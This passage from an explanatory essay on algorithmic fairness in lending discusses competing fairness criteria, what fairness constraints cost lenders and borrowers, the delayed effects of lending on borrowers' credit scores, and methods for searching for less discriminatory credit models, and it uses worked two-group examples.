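David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds in *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). His argument is the strongest one for Ruth's position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Grant stresses that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so reliable people among them struggle to show that they are reliable. He calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Among people who would repay, 84% in group A have a file that satisfies the lender, compared with 46% in group B.

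This describes what has gone wrong for Ruth better than the error rate alone does, but equalized odds may not fix the problem. Under the equalized-odds policy from the previous section, a lottery would give Ruth about a 30% chance of a loan, but she would still have no way to show that she deserved one.

Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) hold a view closer to Hellman's. According to the encyclopedia, they think fairness requires caring equally about each group, and that a difference in the ratio of errors is initial evidence of a failure to care. But the ratios in the example come from applying a single cut-off to groups with different mixes of risk, so a lender that cared equally about each group could easily produce them.

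Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to keep both equalized odds and predictive parity by applying them to matched pairs of people who are alike except for the protected characteristic. In the example, one can match 400 high scorers and 200 low scorers from A with the same numbers from B. In each matched group, the lender approves 72% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, and 90% of approved borrowers repay. The two criteria no longer conflict, but the matched comparison also no longer shows any sign that the lender treated Ruth unfairly.

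The matching leaves out 400 of B's low scorers, who have no counterpart in A. Some critics see their exclusion as the central problem. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex are partly made up of the circumstances that matching controls for, such as being steered towards or away from certain subjects at school. If they are right, a Black applicant and a White applicant with the same income and neighbourhood may differ in more than race, and comparing them can't isolate the effect of race.

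### What calibration leaves out

Calibration also has critics. Hellman imagines a professor whose exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. She says we can't decide whether the men have a grievance until we know whether the errors raise or lower their grades. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, says that in ordinary hiring people don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and he doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

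Long defends calibration by arguing that a miscalibrated score works like a hidden double standard. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of repaying in group A but 96% in group B, a lender using a single cut-off would unknowingly hold borrowers in B to a stricter standard. This argument is strong when the error counts against the disadvantaged group. It is weaker for the blind model in the audit by Coots and colleagues, which was miscalibrated in Black borrowers' favour because it underestimated their risk.

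Hedden notices that the input rule can conflict with calibration. If group membership is the only available clue to a real difference in risk, a predictor must use it to be calibrated. He would then be inclined to give up blindness to group membership. A lender following him would build the aware model, but his argument doesn't require the lender to charge Black borrowers more as a result.

Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker requirement than calibration, called base rate tracking, under which each group's average score should reflect its base rate. He appeals to the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The lender in the example passes, since average scores are 86% in A and 78% in B, so Ruth has no complaint under this measure either. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that fairness sometimes requires ignoring such differences, as when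 airports screen every passenger's bags. The requirement is also very easy to meet, since a lender could pass by scoring 780 randomly chosen members of B at 100% and the rest at zero. Even so, it conflicts with equalised odds outside trivial cases, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Suppose the lender stops reading applications from B and gives all 1,000 people the same score, the group's average repayment rate of 78%. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 78% of the people who receive it repay. But with a cut-off of 80%, the lender rejects everyone in B, including the 400 high scorers it used to approve. Long, who thinks calibration is necessary but not sufficient for fairness, gives redlining as an example of this problem.

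A lender can do something similar through neglect. Suppose half of B's 600 low scorers have always paid their rent on time, and 90% of them would repay a loan, compared with 50% of the other half. The average across both halves is 70%, so the existing score is calibrated. Ruth is one of the reliable renters. If the lender collected rent records, it could approve 300 more people without changing its cut-off, and the share of B's repayers with a loan would rise from 46% to 81%, close to A's 84%. The scores would be calibrated both before and after. Blattner and Nelson's finding that credit scores are noisier for under-served groups suggests that such gaps in information are common, though real rent records would rarely divide borrowers so sharply.

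The renters also illustrate Hu's 2025 objection to supporters of calibration, who say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated for B as a whole may be badly wrong for B's reliable renters. Hu argues that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Hedden could reply that only some groups matter morally, but he would then need to explain which ones, and his example of the rooms was supposed to make that unnecessary.

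Seth Lazar and Jake Stone offer a standard that fits Ruth's case well. According to the encyclopedia's summary, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They base this on the group's actual history, so it wouldn't apply to rooms. Under this standard, Ruth can object to the missing rent records. That complaint is more precise than one about error rates, and the lender can act on it. If the lender replies that its scores are calibrated, it has shown very little, because ordinary training tends to produce calibration anyway, as *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* found.

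### When the injustice lies outside the model

Suppose the lender has collected every useful record and group B still repays less often. Hedden argues that in this case, unequal results don't necessarily mean that the predictor is unfair. The unfairness may lie in society, in how the lender uses the scores, or in side effects such as stereotypes. Beigang also distinguishes between fair predictions and fair allocations.

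Hedden compares credit scoring with a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. He thinks a city would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for the poor than to scrap the charge or exempt them. By the same reasoning, a lender should keep its accurate scores, and either governments should deal with the causes of B's lower repayment rate or the lender should adjust its cut-offs.

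Hedden also accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair, because the tax cut may never come and a company that sells scores can't make banks use them well. He leaves open how far the duty to do so goes, and whether private companies owe less than public bodies.

Even if society caused a difference in risk, a lender may still owe something to the people it refuses because of that difference. Hellman's duty not to compound injustice and Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality both apply to lenders with accurate scores. The lender didn't cause the inequality, though, and competitors can undercut it if it alone accepts losses to reduce it. These are serious reasons against requiring one lender to make unprofitable loans until the gap closes, but they hardly justify refusing to collect rent records that would let it lend to Ruth at a profit.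 A duty to look for better information at reasonable cost is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to lend at a loss.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, thinks most definitions of algorithmic fairness favour lenders from the start, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. The criticism fits calibration with a single cut-off, the rule that would make the crude bank the most money. Kasy would instead ask how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. For the low scorers in B, that means counting the harm a refusal does to Ruth and the other 419 who would repay, and also what a loan would do to the 180 who would default. This is a better question, but it is much harder to answer from a lender's records, and people would still disagree about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

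### The effort a refused borrower needs

Ruth will probably want to know what she would have to change to get the loan. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) propose judging lenders partly by how much refused applicants would have to change to qualify. One applicant might need $200 more income, while a similar applicant needs $400. If the larger burden regularly falls on one group, they call the difference "masked inequality", which measures based only on current decisions can miss.

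One measure of fairness compares the average effort that refused applicants in each group would need to get approved. Effort is the smallest weighted total of feasible changes that would take an applicant over the cut-off. One version treats each change separately. The other uses a causal model, so that a rise in income also lowers the ratio of debt to income. Training penalises the lending model for unequal effort to reduce the gap between groups. This requires knowing each past applicant's group, although the finished model doesn't take it as an input.

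In the mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men to get approved, even when the model satisfied standard fairness measures. The simpler penalty cut this gap by more than half, with modest changes in prediction and broadly stable credit losses. The causal version cut it by more than 90%, but credit losses rose and prediction worsened more. Risk-adjusted returns fell under both versions but stayed positive.

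Unlike the other measures, the proposal takes into account that a refusal does less damage if the borrower can soon reverse it. But average effort has its own inframarginality problem. If three refused women each need another $200 and a fourth applies who needs $1,000, the women's average doubles to $400, though the first three are as close to a loan as before. A lender could also close the gap by making it harder for refused men to qualify. Somebody also has to choose how to weight effort, since an extra $200 a month is harder to find for a woman whose employer underpays her.

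## What fairness constraints cost lenders and borrowers

A lender that predicts repayment accurately and cares only about profit will earn less under any fairness rule that changes its decisions. Estimates of the reduction range from about 4% to about 60% of profit, depending on the rule, the data and the method of imposing it. Borrowers can lose too, because a rule that increases lending to a disadvantaged group may also increase defaults in that group.

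### Why a single cut-off earns the most

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses it 3, in thousands of dollars. If q is an applicant's chance of repaying, the expected profit on the loan is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 3 = 4q − 3

which is positive when q is above 75%. Total expected profit is the sum of these amounts, so the lender does best by approving everyone above 75% and nobody below. Once it knows q, an applicant's group makes no difference to the profit. Any rule that changes the list of approvals must either add a loan with an expected loss or remove one with an expected profit.

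In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied how judges decide which defendants to detain before trial. They proved that the best policy without a fairness constraint applies the same cut-off to everyone, while the best policy satisfying demographic parity gives each group its own. Separate cut-offs are also best when the rule allows a small gap between groups in mistaken detentions. Using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and keeping the share detained at 30%, they estimated that demographic parity would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%.

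*Cherry on the Cake*, a 2024 paper on fairness and optimization, gives a more general, intuitive argument that a fairness rule shrinks the set of models a lender can choose from and probably excludes the best one. Neither argument shows that the loss is large. The proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues also assumes accurate risk estimates and counts only immediate costs and benefits, and both assumptions matter in lending.

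### The price in the two-group example

In the example from the earlier sections, 90% of high scorers and 70% of low scorers would repay. The lender therefore expects to gain 0.6 on each loan to a high scorer and lose 0.2 on each loan to a low scorer. The table shows the most profitable way to satisfy each rule when the lender knows every applicant's group.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Defaults | Profit |
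|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 400 | 120 | 720 |
| Demographic parity | 800 | 800 | 240 | 640 |
| Equal opportunity | 800 | 818 | 245 | 636 |
| Equalized odds | 593 | 577 | 152 | 560 |

Demographic parity adds 400 loans in group B, of which 280 are repaid and 120 default. This lowers the lender's profit by $80,000, or 11%, which is about $290 for each additional borrower who repays. (The lender could also reach parity by refusing half of A's high scorers, as in the earlier table, but its profit would then be only $480,000.) Equal opportunity requires a few more loans in B and costs slightly more. Equalized odds costs twice as much as demographic parity because the lender has to turn away 207 profitable customers in A.

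All of these policies treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A lender that knew only the scores would have to give high and low scorers the same chance of a loan to satisfy the three rules. Its most profitable option would be to approve everybody, which would earn 560 and result in 360 defaults. Adding the input rule to demographic parity would therefore raise the cost from 80 to 160. Real applications contain more information than a high or low score, so a blind lender would usually have better options, but it can't beat the best policy available to a lender that also knows the group.

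### Three places to impose a rule

An engineer can impose an outcome rule by changing the training data, the training objective or the decisions based on the finished score. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) catalogues more than twenty such algorithms.

Reweighing changes the training data. It gives each past borrower a weight:

weight = share expected if group and repayment were unrelated / actual share

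In the example, 82% of all applicants would repay and half belong to B, so one would expect B's repayers to make up 41% of the total. They actually make up 39%, so each gets a weight of 1.05. B's defaulters each get a weight of 0.82. These weights make the two groups appear to have the same base rate, and the engineer then trains the model in the usual way.

Reweighing may not change the lender's decisions. If the model uses only whether a score is high or low, reweighing moves its estimated chance of repayment from 90% to about 89% for high scores and from 70% to about 72% for low scores. With a cut-off of 75%, the lender still approves the same people.

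An algorithm called the prejudice remover works on the training objective. It adds a penalty for predictions that reveal an applicant's group:

total penalty = prediction penalty + η × PI

The prejudice index, PI, is a sum over every combination of a decision d and a group g:

PI = Σ P(d, g) × ln[ P(d, g) / (P(d) × P(g)) ]

The index is zero when the two groups have equal approval rates. The lender's original decisions, with approval rates of 80% and 40%, give an index of about 0.086. The engineer chooses η, which sets how much accuracy can be lost to reduce the index.

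Reject option classification changes decisions after the model has scored applicants, without changing the model. Among applicants whose scores fall in the band where the model is least certain, it approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the others. This amounts to giving the disadvantaged group a looser cut-off.

Group-specific cut-offs explicitly use the protected characteristic, so the lender must know or guess each new applicant's group. Reweighing and the prejudice remover can use past borrowers' group membership during training and still produce a model that does not take it as an input. They are therefore more attractive to someone who accepts the input rule, though a strict defender of blindness may still object to training on group membership.

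But changing cut-offs is easier in practice than replacing a scoring model. A bank needs only the scores to change its cut-offs, while Kozodoi and colleagues note that replacing the model may require a regulator's approval.

### What the experiments measured

Hardt and colleagues tested their fairness measures on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, along with each person's race. They counted a person as a defaulter if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The imagined lender broke even if 82% of its loans were repaid, so each default lost it about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earned.

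| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single credit-score cut-off reduced profit by 0.7% because the same score did not mean exactly the same risk in every group, and the theorem's single cut-off applies to risk. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities, and the lender had to be as inaccurate with everyone as it was with the group it predicted worst. Hardt and colleagues count this in the rule's favour because it puts the cost of poor predictions on the lender, who can improve them, while the applicant cannot.

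Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, which was far more common than default on a particular new loan, so these are not the profits of a real lender.

Kozodoi and colleagues came closer to a commercial test. They applied eight algorithms to seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants and compared each with an unconstrained model. The protected characteristic was age, with applicants under 25 as the disadvantaged group, so the results don't directly measure effects by race or gender. The table gives average changes for the three algorithms described above. The gap in error rates measures how far a model is from equalized odds.

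| Algorithm | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23% | −61% |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | −9% |
| Reject option classification | −31% | −75% |

The algorithms that narrowed the gap substantially cost much more profit than the one that narrowed it only a little. Some did badly on both counts. When Kozodoi and colleagues applied the equalized odds method proposed by Hardt and colleagues to new data, it cost about 60% of profit and widened the gap by 11%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible cut-offs on accurate scores. An algorithm has to estimate its cut-offs from limited records, and the smallest data set contained only about 190 people under 25.

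Kozodoi and colleagues also picked out the best results from all the algorithms. On average, a lender could bring the gap in error rates below 20 percentage points for about 5% of its profit, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply, which is too generous because a gap of 20 points is still large. They also identified the best results using the test data, so a lender choosing an algorithm in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

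Even so, there is good reason to expect the first improvements to cost little. Under the profit formula above, the expected loss on an applicant is only 0.04 at a 74% chance of repaying, but 0.2 at 70% and 0.6 at 60%. A lender that relaxes its cut-off slightly takes on people who almost qualified, but to close a large gap completely, it may have to lend to people who are much more likely to default.

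### The fairness–accuracy frontier

A lender choosing among models can discard any model that another beats on both fairness and accuracy. The remaining models form the fairness–accuracy frontier, where improving one measure worsens the other. In the two-group example, which uses profit in place of accuracy, the cheapest way to narrow the approval gap is to lend to B's low scorers. Each of these loans narrows the gap by a tenth of a point and reduces profit by 0.2, so the frontier is a straight line from a profit of 720 with a 40-point gap to a profit of 640 with no gap.

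Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, propose that lenders make this choice explicitly, in four steps:

1. Define the objectives and decide how to measure them.
2. Build several models and calculate how each performs.
3. Look for proxies and ask whether the lender can justify using them.
4. Choose the model that best fits the lender's priorities.

One study compared lending algorithms on 100,000 American mortgage applications from 2011, half of them approved and half refused. The refusal rate for Black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower with a random forest than with a simpler model called naive Bayes. By the study's measure, the random forest also supported about $55 million more lending, equivalent to 368 typical mortgages, from a budget of $1 billion. Because it did better on both counts, a lender could reject naive Bayes without a moral debate.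 Choosing between a single decision tree and logistic regression was harder, because the tree supported about $16 million more lending but had a refusal rate for Black applicants that was 3.8 points higher.

Expressing the choice in loans and refusals is more useful than listing failed fairness tests, but the figures themselves deserve little weight. The public mortgage data don't show who defaulted, so Lee and Floridi assumed that everyone the lenders had approved repaid and everyone they had refused would have defaulted. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with past lenders' decisions, and a model that copied any prejudice in those decisions would score well.

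In practice, a lender also has to estimate the frontier from limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which they revised in October 2026, study a lender that must use one model for two groups. The lender tries to minimise

λ × (error for one group) + (1 − λ) × (error for the other)

where λ expresses how much it cares about each group's errors. If one group makes up 90% of applicants, setting λ at 0.9 gives every person equal weight, while 0.5 gives the two groups equal weight. Fallah and colleagues measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' prediction errors, so their results don't translate directly into approval rates.

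Limited data can provably affect the groups unevenly. The estimated model may be only slightly worse overall than the one the lender wanted, yet have a larger error for one group and a smaller error for the other. A lender could choose λ carefully and still end up with a model that fits quite different priorities. More data helps slowly, because the bound on the deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Halving it takes about four times as many borrowers from each group.

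The remedy depends on how similarly the same characteristics predict default in the two groups. If the relationships are similar, the lender should collect more data on the group that gets more weight and whose characteristics vary more. If they are very different, and the lender has no other information about its applicants, it should collect repayment records from similar numbers in each group. This is mainly a theoretical result about linear models, though Fallah and colleagues find similar effects in an approximation for logistic regression, which lenders commonly use.

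### Why the estimates differ

The cost of demographic parity depends heavily on how much the lender loses from each default. If each default in the two-group example lost 4.6, as in the experiment by Hardt and colleagues, instead of 3, parity would cost a third of the lender's profit instead of a ninth. The cheapest way to reach parity would then be to refuse 400 of A's high scorers. Nobody in B would gain a loan, which might surprise a regulator who imposed parity to help that group.

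Kozodoi and colleagues assumed much smaller losses. In their calculations, a default cost the lender about 27.5% of the loan on average, close to the 26.6% that a repaid loan earned. This makes their percentages hard to compare with those from the 2003 credit scores, as do the different algorithms and protected characteristics.

The lender's cost also depends on the size of the group. If B had only 100 applicants, with the same mix of scores, the lender could reach parity with 40 extra loans and lose 1.6% of its profit. A rule that protects a small minority can therefore cost the lender little and still make a great difference to that group. But the rule may be harder to apply accurately, because the lender has fewer records to learn from.

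More recent studies suggest that the choice of model and variables can matter as much as the choice of rule. Bono and colleagues (2021) compared traditional scorecards with machine learning on a large UK credit dataset. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* reports that they found machine learning predicted better without systematically making outcomes less fair. In the American mortgage data studied by Fuster and colleagues, by contrast, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. The *Rank Graduation* paper tested four kinds of model on US mortgage data in 2026. Models built from decision trees were more accurate than logistic regression and spread errors more evenly across racial groups, but significant disparities remained in all four.

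*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), by Hurlin and colleagues, offers a statistical test of whether a model is fair and a way to find the variables responsible if it isn't. The *Rank Graduation* paper reports that deleting such variables and retraining the model may not restore fairness, since other variables substitute for the deleted ones, and can greatly reduce accuracy. Neutralising a variable's effect without retraining the model sometimes made it fairer with little loss of accuracy.

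A lender cannot reliably predict from these comparisons what a fairness constraint would cost. It would have to calculate the cost from its own loans and losses.

### When the conflict shrinks or disappears

The claim that a binding rule must cost a lender money assumes that the lender's risk estimates are accurate. If the lender overestimates the risk of a disadvantaged group, a rule that makes it lend more to that group could raise its profit.

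Biased records are one source of such errors. Suppose the lender records a default whenever someone falls 90 days behind, and a third of the recorded defaulters among B's low scorers later pay in full at no cost to the lender. The low scorers' true repayment rate is then 80% instead of 70%, and each loan to them has an expected profit of 0.2. The 400 extra loans under demographic parity would add 80 to the lender's profit, bringing it to 800. From its own records, the lender would have assumed that the rule was costing it money.

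Such mistakes are hard to discover because lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. If a lender wrongly refuses all of B's low scorers, it will have no repayment records that could reveal the mistake. Lee and Floridi suggest that if a lender believes its data overstate the risk of Black borrowers, it should lend to more of them, even if its predictions look less precise for a while, because the new records will show their true risk.

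In the example, the lender could test its estimate by approving 200 of B's low scorers at random. If the estimate of 70% is right, the lender can expect to lose 40 on the experiment. If the true rate is 80%, 200 loans would usually be enough to reveal it, and the lender could then earn an extra 120 on each similar set of applications. This is a good argument for running the experiment, though the borrowers who default during it bear part of the cost.

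The missing information could also show that a group is riskier than the lender thinks. Lee and Floridi give the example of Black workers who have less secure jobs because of discrimination, a risk that their recorded incomes may not reveal. The blind model in the audit by Coots and colleagues underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Distrust of the data is therefore a reason to collect more, but it doesn't by itself show that an outcome rule costs nothing.

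Thin credit files, which contain few loans or only a short history, can leave a lender with an estimate of risk that is right for a group on average but fails to separate its safe members from its risky ones. Blattner and Nelson studied this using credit reports for 50 million Americans, which they linked to data on mortgages, property and personal characteristics. To learn about people whom mortgage lenders had refused, they looked at whether those people defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

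The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was about 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for those with low incomes. Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model could fix this. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight in training made much difference. Differences in credit files, such as how many loans they covered and how far back they went, explained about half of the gap.

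Blattner and Nelson also built a model of how mortgage lenders use this information. They estimated that the standard deviation of the random error was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. If the scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though lending to them made economic sense.

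This is the most hopeful evidence on the cost of fairness, because it suggests that much of the gap comes from a lack of information that also hurts lenders. However, the evidence is from a simulation that holds people's actual default risk constant, ignores interest rates, and assumes the missing information is available, though someone would still have to collect it.

The gain from better information could be large. In the earlier case of the reliable renters, the 300 extra loans would add 180 to the lender's profit, before the cost of getting the rent records, and cut the approval gap from 40 points to 10. No fairness constraint on the old data could do both, because it would only choose a point on the existing frontier, and these gains require moving the frontier with better information.

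Refusals also help to keep credit files thin. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, and so looks uncertain to the next lender. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". A lender that counts only this year's profit will miss the longer-term benefit of lending to these applicants, much of which may go to its competitors.

### What happens to borrowers after the decision

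More approvals are not always good for the people approved. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask how a fairness rule changes a group's average credit score after one round of lending. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them. If repaying adds 50 points and defaulting takes away 100, a borrower's expected change is

q × 50 − (1 − q) × 100

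where q is again the chance of repaying. The change is positive when q is above two-thirds. The lender in the example breaks even at 75%, so borrowers whose chance lies between 67% and 75% would gain on average from loans that lose the lender money. A fairness rule does most good when it reaches these people and least when it reaches people below 67%.

Suppose group B has only 100 applicants, 40 high scorers and 60 low scorers, while A still has 1,000. With no rule, the lender approves B's high scorers, and B's average score rises by 14 points. Under demographic parity, the lender also approves 40 of B's low scorers, because it loses less money that way than by refusing 400 good customers in A. The effect on B depends on how likely those low scorers are to repay.

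| Low scorers who would repay | Average change for each extra borrower | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +5 | +16 |
| 60% | −10 | +10 |
| 40% | −40 | −2 |

If 70% of the extra borrowers repay, the rule helps group B. At 60%, the group's average credit score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call "relative harm". At 40%, the average falls, which they call "active harm". Even at 70%, three of every ten extra borrowers lose 100 points, while the other seven gain 50.

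Equal opportunity doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that it can do better than demographic parity in some cases and worse in others. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If nearly all of that group's repayers have excellent scores, the lender may already approve a larger share of its repayers than of the other group's, despite approving fewer of its members overall. Equalising those shares could then mean approving fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

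The model depends on several assumptions:

- The score contains everything relevant to repayment, so people with the same score are equally likely to repay whatever their group.
- A refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged.
- The lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.
- The analysis covers one round of lending.

Under the third assumption, a lender that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score. This assumption is plausible when a default costs the lender most of the loan, but less so when the lender can recover its money from a borrower whose credit record is ruined. The assumption about refusals is also weak. A refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender, lose a job because they can't buy a car, or still have little credit history. Liu and colleagues explain how to add such harms to the model, which would make extra approvals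 look better.

They also consider lenders that underestimate a disadvantaged group's scores. Such a lender approves too few of the group's members, so a fairness rule is more likely to help them and less likely to harm them. The danger to borrowers, like the cost to the lender, is therefore greatest when the original risk estimates are accurate.

Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations using the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues, and the results agreed with it. They assumed how much each repayment or default would change a score, and did not follow actual borrowers. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (2025) addresses the harder problem of setting cut-offs repeatedly while earlier decisions change later applicants. Its method earned more and broke its fairness limits less than the alternatives tested, but the data were wholly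 or partly artificial.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender wanting to help a disadvantaged group choose the cut-off that raises the group's average score most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, a lender willing to lose 12 in profit could approve all 60 of B's low scorers if each had a 70% chance of repaying, and the group's average would rise by 17 points. If the chance were 60%, it would approve none of them. Either decision could leave the approval rates unequal.

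This is a more sensible aim than equal approval rates for their own sake, if the lender can predict how loans affect people. But it also gives the lender much power to decide what is good for its customers. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying might reasonably risk her credit score for a loan that would let her keep her job.

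## Searching for less discriminatory models

A lender can sometimes narrow the gap between groups with little or no loss of accuracy. Many models can predict default about equally well but approve different applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. The first model a lender builds is only one of these, and its gap may be larger than the lender's business requires.

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for loans of the same size, and 400 in each group would repay. The lender's first model gives heavy weight to unbroken employment, which counts against women who took a few years off to raise children. A second model gives it less weight and relies more on other inputs.

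| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Women refused who would repay | 90 | 60 |
| Men refused who would repay | 10 | 40 |
| Women approved who would default | 20 | 20 |
| Men approved who would default | 30 | 30 |
| Women approved | 66% | 72% |
| Men approved | 84% | 78% |

Each model wrongly refuses 100 people and wrongly approves 50, so the two are equally accurate and profitable. But the approval gap is 18 points with the first model and 6 with the second, because their mistakes affect different applicants.

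Often nobody has deliberately chosen one model over another. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, note that the outcome of training can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random choices. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a model is hardly "necessary" if reasonable effort would turn up an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity, and that such alternatives are likely to exist in nearly all cases.

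### How a search works

1. Measure the current gap. Lenders often use the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the example it is 66/84, or 0.79, for the first model and 72/78, or 0.92, for the second.
2. Train many candidate models by varying the inputs, the training sample, the random seed or the settings that control training.
3. Set a tolerance for lost accuracy, and discard the candidates that exceed it.
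4. Measure the gap for each remaining candidate, and discard any that creates a serious new gap for another group.
5. Choose the candidate with the smallest gap.
6. Retest it on applicants whose records played no part in training or choosing it.

The lender has to know or infer applicants' race and gender to measure the gaps, but the candidate models don't need either as an input.

The last step matters because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually too low. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest measured gap would typically be about 7.5 points. The lender would appear to have removed a quarter of the gap, but the gap among new applicants would still be about 10 points.

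Practice varies widely, according to Upturn, a research and advocacy group that helped interview 35 people in the field for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). A few interviewees described training thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some lenders accept an alternative if its performance is within the margin of error of the current model's, or if it still beats an older model.

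Even a small tolerance can hide large shifts in who gets a loan, as Coots and colleagues found with AUC in their audit. A lender should therefore also check who newly gets a loan and whether they can repay it.

### Finding an alternative or ruling one out

Trial and error can find a better model, but it can't show that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turned the search into an optimisation problem that can do either:

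minimise Δ(f)

subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

Here f is a candidate model, FNR is the share of repayers it refuses, and FPR is the share of defaulters it approves. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's rates, and the two ε terms set the tolerance. Δ is the gap between groups. In the experiments, this is the difference in FNR, so closing it achieves equal opportunity. Limiting the two error rates separately rules out candidates that maintain overall accuracy by making fewer of the mistakes that cost the lender little and more of those that cost it a lot.

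The method covers linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. The software divides the possible weights into regions and discards each region that cannot contain a better model than the best found so far. If it finishes, it has either found the linear model with the smallest gap on those records or proved that no linear model meets the limits, though a more complex model might do better.

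Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two kinds of current model and three situations: normal lending, tighter lending standards and lower repayment rates. They trained the current model on 60% of the records, searched on another 20% and tested the results on the rest. The search found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and the improvement held on the test records in 15.

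The most striking result came from 10,459 credit records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Under the current model, the rate of wrongful refusals differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with thin credit files and other applicants. The alternative cut that difference to 3.3 points and slightly reduced both kinds of error. Some lenders use thin files as a proxy for protected characteristics in internal audits, but having a thin file is not itself a protected characteristic, so this result doesn't establish how much a search would reduce a racial gap.

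The audits of 1,000 German credit records deserve more suspicion. In one, the search for an alternative model used only about 200 people's records. On those records, the current model refused 36% of the people who repaid, and the alternative refused none of them. With so few records, the search probably fitted the alternative to the peculiarities of those people.

### Two excuses for not searching

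A lender might say that no fairer model could match its current profit. Laufer and colleagues prove when this is true. They define a model's utility as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of repayers approved and λ is the weight on approving defaulters. If group 1 has the higher base rate, decisions with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exist exactly when U is no higher than

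U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

The groups have n₁ and n₂ members and base rates BR₁ and BR₂. Overall, there are n₊ repayers and n₋ defaulters.

In the earlier example of groups A and B, a repaid loan earned $1,000 and a default lost $3,000, which makes λ about 0.66 and U* about 0.95. A lender with perfect foresight would approve all 1,640 repayers and earn $1,640,000. Its cheapest way to equalise approval rates would be to refuse 80 of A's repayers, leaving $1,560,000, which is the threshold in dollars. The actual lender earned $720,000, so it can't claim that equal approval rates are mathematically incompatible with its profit.

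However, the fairer decisions in the theorem may depend on knowing who will repay. The same lender, when it had only high and low scores, lost at least $80,000 by equalising approval rates. Laufer and colleagues say their theorem doesn't mean such alternatives are always available or easy to find. The theorem refutes the claim that a fairer alternative is impossible, but a lender could still search in good faith and find none.

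The second excuse is that searching takes too much computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, even for a lender with full information about the population, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But they show that a lender with that information could efficiently get as close as it liked to the smallest possible gap. If the standard requires only a meaningful improvement, the difficulty of finding the best model is a poor excuse for not searching.

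### Comparing kinds of model

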